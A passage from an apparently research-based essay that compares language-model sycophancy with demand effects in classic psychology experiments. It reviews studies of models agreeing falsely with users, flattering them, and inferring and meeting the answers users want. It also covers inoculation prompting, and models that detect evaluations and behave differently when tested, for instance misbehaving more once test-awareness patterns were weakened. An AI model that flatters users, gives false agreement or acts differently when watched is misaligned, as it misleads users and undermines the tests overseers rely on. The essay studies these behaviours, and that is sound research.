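| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 18 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 42 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 32 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 | 50 | 79 |

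In five of the six model families Parikh followed over time, older models agreed at least as often after "right?" as after the neutral question, while the newest agreed less often after "right?". On its own, this looks like progress, since recent models may be detecting that the user wants confirmation and not giving it automatically.

But most of the resistant models do agree more often if the user asks in another way. Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with its neutral rate, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Most of the resistant models Parikh tested were no more critical when the user was only "leaning toward" Luna, so a kind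 reluctance to argue with a decision already made probably doesn't explain the agreement.

Orne thought that subjects try especially hard to be honest when the experimenter's wishes are too obvious. That would explain why "right?" gets less agreement than "maybe?", but not why an open statement of preference such as "I've settled on" gets so much. A model that worked out what the user wanted and responded to it consistently should treat "right?" and "I've settled on" alike. The models seem instead to have learned different responses to different wordings, which fits the habit view better. Developers may have trained them to resist one familiar way of seeking agreement but not the others, although Parikh's data can't show what the developers did.

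Some of the older models' agreement was apparently just a learned habit of saying the word "yes". When Parikh had the models answer with the letters A and B instead of "yes" and "no", the extra agreement that "right?" had produced fell from 32 points to 4 in MythoMax and from 16 to zero in Qwen-2.5-72B. The newer models' resistance remained in almost every case after the labels changed.

The size of these effects depends on the neutral question. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", hardly any model agreed more after "right?" and 81 agreed significantly less. When the user listed both cat names, the average effect of "right?" almost disappeared. Part of the advantage of "maybe?" may also come from its literal meaning, since a model can truthfully say that either name might be better. Because the answers were short, a "no" could mean that the model disagreed or was declining to choose for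 the user. The difference between "right?" and "maybe?" is the safest result, because it held under every wording in nearly every model.

Parikh also compared published copies of four open models, saved at different stages of training, to see when the habit appeared. Before the later stages, which teach a model to behave as an assistant, none of the four agreed reliably more with "maybe?" than with "right?". By the end all of them did, by 10 to 28 points. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of saying "I've settled on" rose from 19 points to 42 during a stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. This resembles Skinner's before-and-after counts, though a single model's jump at one stage doesn't prove that preference training is always responsible.

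### Views the user has not stated

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how models behave when they have to infer a user's politics. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had models explain political topics with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views.

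The history made explanations more like the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the politics of 45 per cent of the students roughly accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71 per cent. A model that infers what the listener thinks and adapts to it would produce this pattern. However, students whose politics were easy to guess had probably written more about politics, so the models could also have been copying their vocabulary and emphasis.

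Agreement with users' personal decisions followed a different pattern, often rising when models had information about the user. The largest increase was 45 per cent, in Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had a short profile of the user instead of the full conversations. But Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 15 per cent even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user. The model could not infer the user's opinions from that conversation, so some of the extra agreement seems to come simply from having had a long conversation. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile.

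Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for inference in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For requests for personal advice, including posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation".

Cheng and colleagues then looked for patterns in two Llama models' internal activity that predicted these descriptions, and strengthened or weakened the patterns while the models were writing. Strengthening the one for "the user wants emotional support" made the answers more validating. Strengthening the one for "the user wants information" made them less so. Nobody could do this to Greenspoon's students, and it is good evidence that something in the models that tracks what the user seems to want affects how agreeable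 they are. (It may track emotional language rather than a wish, since the two usually occur together.)

Asking a model to describe the user's wishes can make its next answer more sycophantic, so the question may partly create the assumption it is meant to reveal. Arthur Staats made the same complaint about Page's questionnaire. The objection applies less to the patterns inside the model, because the researchers could strengthen them without asking the model anything.

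The same intervention had only small and erratic effects on factual questions. So a model that tells someone she was right to ignore her sister's calls may be responding to an inferred need for comfort, while a model that changes an exam answer to C may just be following the student's suggestion.

### The same opinion from somebody else

If an assistant agrees with a user because it treats her opinion as evidence, its answer should shift nearly as much when the same opinion comes from someone else who is equally likely to be right. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *BASIL* to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities on questions such as how an unfinished negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. The prompt contained no opinion, an opinion attributed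 to a person with a common first name, or the same opinion introduced with "I".

They measured changes in log odds, so a change from 50 to 60 per cent counts about the same as a change from 90 to 93. The next table applies their average results to a question where a model starts at 50 per cent.

| Model | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
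| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini shifted 8 points toward a stranger's opinion and 10 toward the user's, so most of its shift could be a reaction to evidence. The two Llama models barely shifted toward a stranger's opinion but did shift toward the user's. A simple habit of repeating any opinion in the prompt would not produce that difference. All six models shifted significantly further for the user than for the stranger, but they are all small or inexpensive, and larger models may behave differently.

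The comparison is imperfect because a user who mentions only that Emma expects the deal to go through may be hinting that they expect it too, in which case some of the shift for "someone else" is also sycophancy. On other questions a user may know more than Emma, but in these experiments neither had special knowledge, so it is hard to see why replacing "Emma" with "I" should matter much.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion made models reason worse. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50 per cent chance of success before it reads that the buyer has raised her offer. It also estimates that buyers are twice as likely to raise their offers in negotiations that succeed as in those that fail. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should now be 67 per cent. If its estimate is 75 and the user's optimism raises it to 80, the error grows from 8 points to 13. If its estimate were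 only 60, a similar push to 65 would bring it closer to 67.

Sycophancy usually increased the error of models that had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced the error of those that had underreacted. An assistant can therefore become more accurate by flattering its user, for reasons unrelated to the facts. However, this part of the method gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so even a sensible adjustment towards an expert's opinion would count as an error if it took the model past 67 per cent.

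Retraining could reduce the special treatment of users. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on answers consistent with its own estimates, and the extra log-odds shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. Its shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. A stranger could now persuade the model almost as easily as the user could, and the model was not much harder to persuade than before. This is an improvement only if the stranger tends to be right.

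### Agreement and praise inside a model

When a model says that 18 minus 12 is 5 because the user said so, it might not know the right answer, or it might be giving an answer it would otherwise reject. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used only questions the models answered correctly without a suggested answer. They compared the models' internal activity when a model agreed with a true claim, agreed with a false one, or praised the user.

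In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, false agreement and true agreement looked almost identical. By about the middle of the network they were clearly different, and praise was different from both throughout. The researchers could increase false agreement by adding its pattern, with little change in true agreement or praise, and they could also change either of those separately. The same method worked on two smaller models.

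Vennemeyer and colleagues took this as evidence that sycophancy is a learned policy and not just a tendency to echo. A model with only a general tendency to agree should not distinguish between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones. A model that does distinguish them resembles Anna, who knew that her rating of the name Bill was wrong. But the difference may show only that the model still represents the correct answer, not that it also represents what the user would like to hear, as Anna does.

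The separation of praise from agreement is stronger evidence. If assistants had learned one general policy of pleasing people, flattery and false agreement would probably rise and fall together. Instead, they seem to be separate behaviors that training happened to reward. Together with the tag questions, this suggests that much of what looks like a single eagerness to please is a collection of habits, although in personal advice some of those habits seem to depend on what the model infers about the user.

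### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a way of training a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A model trained on these answers normally went on to use Spanish and capitals for everything. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

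In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on sycophancy. In every training example, a user proposed a correct solution to a maths problem, and an assistant praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through it. A small model, Gemma 2B, learned from these examples to confirm users' solutions even when they were wrong. If the training prompts included "Behave as if the above solution is correct", the model confirmed wrong solutions less often when later prompted without that sentence.

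Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly did not reduce false agreement, which fits the evidence from Qwen that praise and false agreement are separate behaviours.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Training changes a model most when the model had given the example answer a low probability. If the model has already been told to expect Spanish, it can easily predict Spanish words and has little left to learn from them. The meaning of the instruction matters, because irrelevant sentences of similar length don't help. In one test, the instruction depended on an invented fact about a character, and it worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

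Models trained with inoculation prompts seem to resemble people whose compliance does not last beyond the laboratory. A woman in Page's experiment marked her husband's name "bad", but presumably did not dislike it afterward. In Cohen's essay experiment, the best-paid students changed their minds least, perhaps because the money was reason enough for what they had written. An inoculation prompt also supplies an outside reason for an answer, and the model shows less of the trained behavior once the prompt is removed.

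This is only an analogy. If dissonance theory is right, Cohen's students were trying to make sense of their own behaviour. The model's weights changed less because the answer was easier to predict, which doesn't require the model to have had a view of its own to protect. The model can also be compared to a conditioned animal, since the instruction could have become part of the surroundings in which it learned to agree, so that removing the instruction weakens the habit.

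The later behaviour of inoculated models gives some support to the comparison with animals. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on examples of bad behaviour such as obvious lies. Inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it had the opposite meaning. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that bring back most of the behaviour are those that put the model in an internal state close to the one the original instruction produced. A person who had understood "do this for the experiment" would be unlikely to start again when told the opposite. These experiments concerned harmful behaviour in general rather than sycophancy, so inoculated flattery may not return in the same way.

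### Where the comparison with Orne's subjects fails

Orne's subjects wanted their participation to be useful to science. An assistant gives up no time by taking part and has no course credit to earn. It can write that it cares about science, but it has learned to write many things, so the statement would be poor evidence of a motive even if the model had one.

Orne could also talk to his subjects afterwards. Those conversations may have been unreliable, but a subject could remember what she had been thinking and might admit it. When a researcher asks an assistant why it agreed, the same training shapes its reply, and the way the researcher asks may affect that reply as much as anything that happened earlier. But researchers can rerun a conversation with an assistant many times with one word changed, which would have settled several arguments about the card task.

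The largest difference between Orne's subjects and assistants is in what the experimenter or user wants from them. Orne's subjects could tell themselves they had agreed to help with a hypothesis, but most people who ask an assistant a question have not recruited it to confirm anything.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) put ordinary users in something like the experimenter's position. Their 557 participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence, and got another example from a chatbot.

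When the chatbot chose random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples, only 5.9 per cent did, about the same as the 8.4 per cent who found it when the researchers told the model to confirm whatever the participant believed. A participant who thought the numbers went up by two might see 8, 10, 12 and feel more certain, though the example fitted the real rule just as well.

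Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would grow more confident in her belief after seeing examples chosen to fit it, if she believed the examples were impartial. If 60 people favoured one rule and 40 another, and each saw only examples chosen to fit their own, the split would stay 60 to 40 but everyone would become more confident.

### When reading expectations is part of the job

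Someone might reply that an assistant would be useless if it didn't infer what people expect, since users rarely spell out everything they want. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) lists expectations drawn from real conversations, such as a document in a colloquial style or a discussion of cyberbullying extended to 800 words. A good assistant should pick up on these, often from hints, and nobody would call it a sycophant for writing 800 words instead of 300.

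A user's wishes become a problem when they change what the assistant presents as true. If she wants her essay on cyberbullying to be chatty, the assistant should make it chatty, but her hope that its main statistic is right has no bearing on whether it is. The assistant should consider any good reasons she has for believing the figure, and give them the same weight as if they came from someone else.

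Atwell and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, and it works well for facts and forecasts. It works less well for a cat's name, where the owner's preference is most of the relevant information. If she has settled on Luna, "yes" may be the best answer, and the 24-point rise in Parikh's experiment is then partly politeness. The same rise would be harder to defend for his questions about which job to take or whether to move to a new city.

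Comfort is the hardest case, because people do sometimes want it from a machine. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would mainly expect in reply to questions that implicitly sought reassurance. People expected comfort or reassurance rather than information in 94 per cent of answers about another person and 58 per cent of answers about an AI system. So when someone tells a model that she has quarrelled with her sister, she often does want sympathy. The model can reply that the quarrel sounds painful without telling her that she was right.

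## Whether tests of assistants measure compliance with the test

An assistant that can infer what a user wants to hear may also be able to infer what a researcher testing it expects. Its score would then depend partly on how obvious the test is.

Language models are unusual subjects because their training text describes the classic experiments and usually gives the results. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models of the time on a little-known game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. People typically ask for 17, but nearly all the more advanced models asked for 19 or 20. Other researchers had found that models matched or outperformed people in a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning. The models could generally recite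 the instructions of the famous games perfectly but not those of the little-known one, so some of their earlier success may have come from memory.

### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour changes when the prompt names the experiment. The benchmark, PsyAgentBench, includes Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was obvious, but several people secretly working for Asch had just given the same wrong answer aloud, and the real subjects went along with them a little over a third of the time.

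In the new version, the model reads the wrong answers of five scripted participants before giving its own. The prompt describes the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in the named condition and as a routine group exercise in the unnamed condition. Each condition has a textbook form, which uses lines, and an invented form, in which the model matches strings of symbols.

In tests with 120 trials per condition, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group on 83.3 per cent of trials with lines and 39.2 per cent of trials with symbols. Two Llama models followed the group on less than 1 per cent of trials in every condition.

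When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In one reply, it wrote that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. So the model had not misjudged the lines. In this it resembles Anna, who marked the name Bill "bad" while liking it as much as ever.

Bose ran three other well-known effects on gpt-oss-120B in the same four conditions:

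- Framing: people tend to prefer a sure option to a gamble when a choice is about lives saved, but not when the same choice is about deaths.
- Anchoring: people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.
- Sunk cost: people continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it.

The table gives the size of each effect. For conformity, this is the percentage of trials on which the model followed the group. For framing and sunk cost, it is the difference in percentage points between two versions of the choice. For anchoring, 0 means the number had no influence and 100 means the model's estimate moved as far as the number did.

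| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | 37 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |
| Framing | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Framing, like conformity, appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. It was larger with invented content, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, since a model repeating a published figure should do best on the published problem. It could still have learned the general pattern that framing experiments are supposed to show. (The comparison rests on one textbook scenario and one type of invented content.)

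Naming the experiment made almost no difference to anchoring, which depended on whether the model already had an answer. The model ignored the anchor number on general-knowledge questions and more or less repeated it on questions about invented quantities. Repeating it may not be a bias, because the number was the only information available.

The model never showed the sunk cost effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that it produces whatever result a named experiment is known for. The effect is famous, and the model could have shown it by choosing to continue. However, in the prompts, continuing had poor prospects and stopping was cheaper. The term "sunk cost" also usually comes with advice to ignore such costs, so naming it may work as a warning.

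### Whether the label is a cue or an instruction

The conformity result looks like a demand effect, since the task stayed the same and the model's behaviour changed when the prompt revealed what the researcher was studying. But this prompt contains the word "conformity", whereas Orne's subjects had to work out the purpose of an experiment from cues. The word may have acted as an instruction to conform, as "pirate" would in a prompt that told the model to take part in a pirate play. Bose raises this possibility and leaves it open.

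The experiments on personality support the same conclusion. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", the larger Llama model followed the group on 46 per cent of trials with lines. That description comes close to telling the model to follow the group. But it produced only 4 per cent conformity with symbols, so the effect seems to have depended on the familiar version of the task as well.

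A model that reproduced Asch's result should have conformed about 37 per cent of the time, but this one conformed 83 per cent of the time. That suggests it was playing a conforming subject rather than imitating the mixture of people Asch tested.

Only one of the three models showed the effect without a personality description, and the framing, anchoring and sunk-cost results all come from that model. These results do not show that assistants in general perform experiments on request.

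The experiment the prompt names also seems to matter. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve published studies and ran them on ten models. One version of the prompt told the model to act as a human participant in a psychological study, and another left out that description. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well the models' results agreed with the published ones on whether each effect occurs and in which direction.

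The first version produced slightly worse agreement in eight of the ten models, and the average fell from about 0.46 to 0.44. If models generally tried to give psychologists the expected result, agreement should have improved. For gpt-oss-120B, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.40, a much smaller change than in the Asch task. However, some models may have recognised these well-known studies without any announcement, in which case the two versions would differ less than they seem to.

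### The missing control

Bose did not run a condition with a wrong label, such as telling the model it was in an anchoring study and then giving it the Asch task. Such a condition would serve the same purpose as Orne's quasi-controls by showing how much of the result a model can produce from the description alone.

At least three explanations would fit the 83 per cent. The model may be obeying the word "conformity", supplying the result it associates with Asch, or acting like a typical psychology subject who makes the usual mistakes. Changing the label would separate them:

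| The prompt says the study is | Obeying the word | Supplying Asch's result | Acting like a typical subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Asch conformity experiment | Follows the group | Follows the group | Follows the group |
| The Asch independence experiment | Gives the right answer | Follows the group | Follows the group |
| An anchoring experiment | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer | Follows the group |

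The "independence" label is the most useful because it names the same experiment with a word that suggests resisting the group rather than conforming to it. It is also fair to Asch, who called one of his papers "Studies of independence and conformity". The predictions for the anchoring label assume that the model doesn't recognise the Asch task without being told. Its perfect score in the unnamed condition doesn't prove this, because it might have recognised the experiment without acting on it.

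A researcher could check by showing the unnamed prompt to the model in a separate conversation and asking what the study is about and how subjects usually respond. This is Orne's pre-experimental inquiry, and it works better with a model than with people in one respect, because questions about the study in one conversation can't influence how the model does the task in another. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a legal article that tests models' judgments of what is reasonable, likewise treats each new conversation as a separate subject.

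### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or acts as if it recognised, that someone is testing it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open models transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and 24 of the models could tell them apart better than chance. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people.

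Some of these models identified tests mainly by their format. When the researchers used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, the best figure fell to 62 per cent, and several models that had done well fell to about 50, the level expected from guessing. Format often does indicate that a prompt is a test, but a model's ability to recognise it is weak evidence that the model can identify the prompt's purpose.

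Models seldom mention that they might be taking a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones, but a judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of their replies. The judge scored replies from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower score if in doubt. When it used a scale from 0 to 100 instead, it found some sign of awareness in more than half of the replies from the Olmo models that had gone through later training. Levin's short and long interviews gave different results about awareness in much the same way.

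Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues report that Knecht and colleagues found little effect in open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests.

When awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior, it usually makes the model look safer. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened some internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. These patterns may have other functions, so weakening them may do more than reduce the model's awareness of being tested.

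Nayan and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affected 35 models' compliance with harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of requests without any addition to the prompt, 13 per cent when the prompt also said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12 per cent when it said instead that the situation was real. Both additions may have made the models more careful, so the lower compliance when a grader was mentioned isn't clear evidence that they were trying to please the grader.

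Awareness of being tested can also make models carry out more harmful tasks. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened the internal patterns associated with this awareness in three models. Strengthening them increased harmful compliance when the details of a task were plainly made up, such as a website with "mock" in its address. When the details looked real, the results varied, and Qwen3 carried out about twice as many harmful tasks when it was made less aware.

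The disagreement may arise partly because a model can take the same request for different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning in 500 responses to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 35 per cent of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 43 per cent when it mentioned a test of what the model could do, such as following instructions, and 80 per cent when it mentioned a test of the model's limits.

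The reasoning might only reflect how dangerous a request looked. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that had not mentioned any test and inserted sentences about a test of either abilities or limits. Sentences about abilities generally led to fewer refusals than sentences about limits. This is close to Page's idea of demand awareness, which depends on which response the subject thinks the experimenter expects.

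### What this means for sycophancy scores

Many sycophancy tests use the same few phrases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which the user objects with "I think it's...". *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses prompts that state an opinion and add "Don't you agree?" *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, lists asking "Are you sure?" as another common method.

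People do tell assistants what they think the answer is, but a bare exam question followed by "I think the answer is B" is an unusual message from someone who wants help. A newer model's training text may also include papers that use exactly this wording to measure sycophancy. A model that detected the test could go along with the suggestion less often than it would in ordinary use, and the test would then understate its sycophancy. It could also treat the sentence as a request to agree with B, which would make the test overstate its sycophancy.

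The evidence that either happens is only indirect. Parikh found that recent models resist "right?" but give way to "I've settled on". That would make sense if they had learned to recognise the more familiar test, but developers may just have trained them not to give way to "right?".

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) looked for signs that fifteen models knew they were being tested. In their written reasoning, the models treated the exchange as a test in an average of 2.7 per cent of cases when the user's preference appeared in the user's message, and in 0.9 per cent when it appeared in a tool's output. These low rates suggest that most sycophancy scores do not result from deliberate reasoning about the test. They don't rule out recognition that is missing from the written reasoning, and the internal differences that Heidari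 and colleagues found could be recognition of this kind.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If the user is wrong in every question, a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addresses this in its benchmark, SycoDrift, by labelling whether each of the user's claims is valid, so that the grader can tell appropriate agreement from sycophancy.

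### Simulated users and real ones

Longer tests often use a second language model to play the user and argue with the assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared these simulated users with real ones. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025. Huang chose about 1,800 in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had a GPT model write the user's next message. A judging model then decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant.

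Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The simulated user pushed back after 27.1 per cent of both. It mostly responded to whether the assistant was right:

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
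| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user, which was supposed to believe it, explained what was wrong with it.

An assistant that gives way to such a user will often be accepting a valid correction. The test then measures how well the assistant responds to fact-checking more than whether it can hold a correct position against someone who is mistaken and annoyed.

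Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better as simulators. Like real users, they pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, but they pushed back far too often, and Sonnet objected to half of all challenges. Real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, and those who left may have been the most annoyed, which could skew the figures for real users. Huang also relied on models to judge both the messages and who was right.

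Even with real messages, results may depend on how researchers reach the assistant. Most people use a chat website or app, while researchers usually send prompts through a programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two using posts from people who described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly, and found that the amount of sycophancy differed. This could happen without the model recognising a test, because companies can give their chat products extra instructions or different settings.

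A more natural test could start from real conversations in which users stated an opinion before asking a question with a known answer. Researchers could prepare three versions of each conversation, with the opinion kept, removed or reversed, and leave everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes and earlier messages. They could also ask the model, in separate conversations, what each version was testing. If the model's answers followed the user's opinion as closely in the conversations it took for real as in those it identified as tests, recognition of the test would be an unlikely explanation for the agreement.
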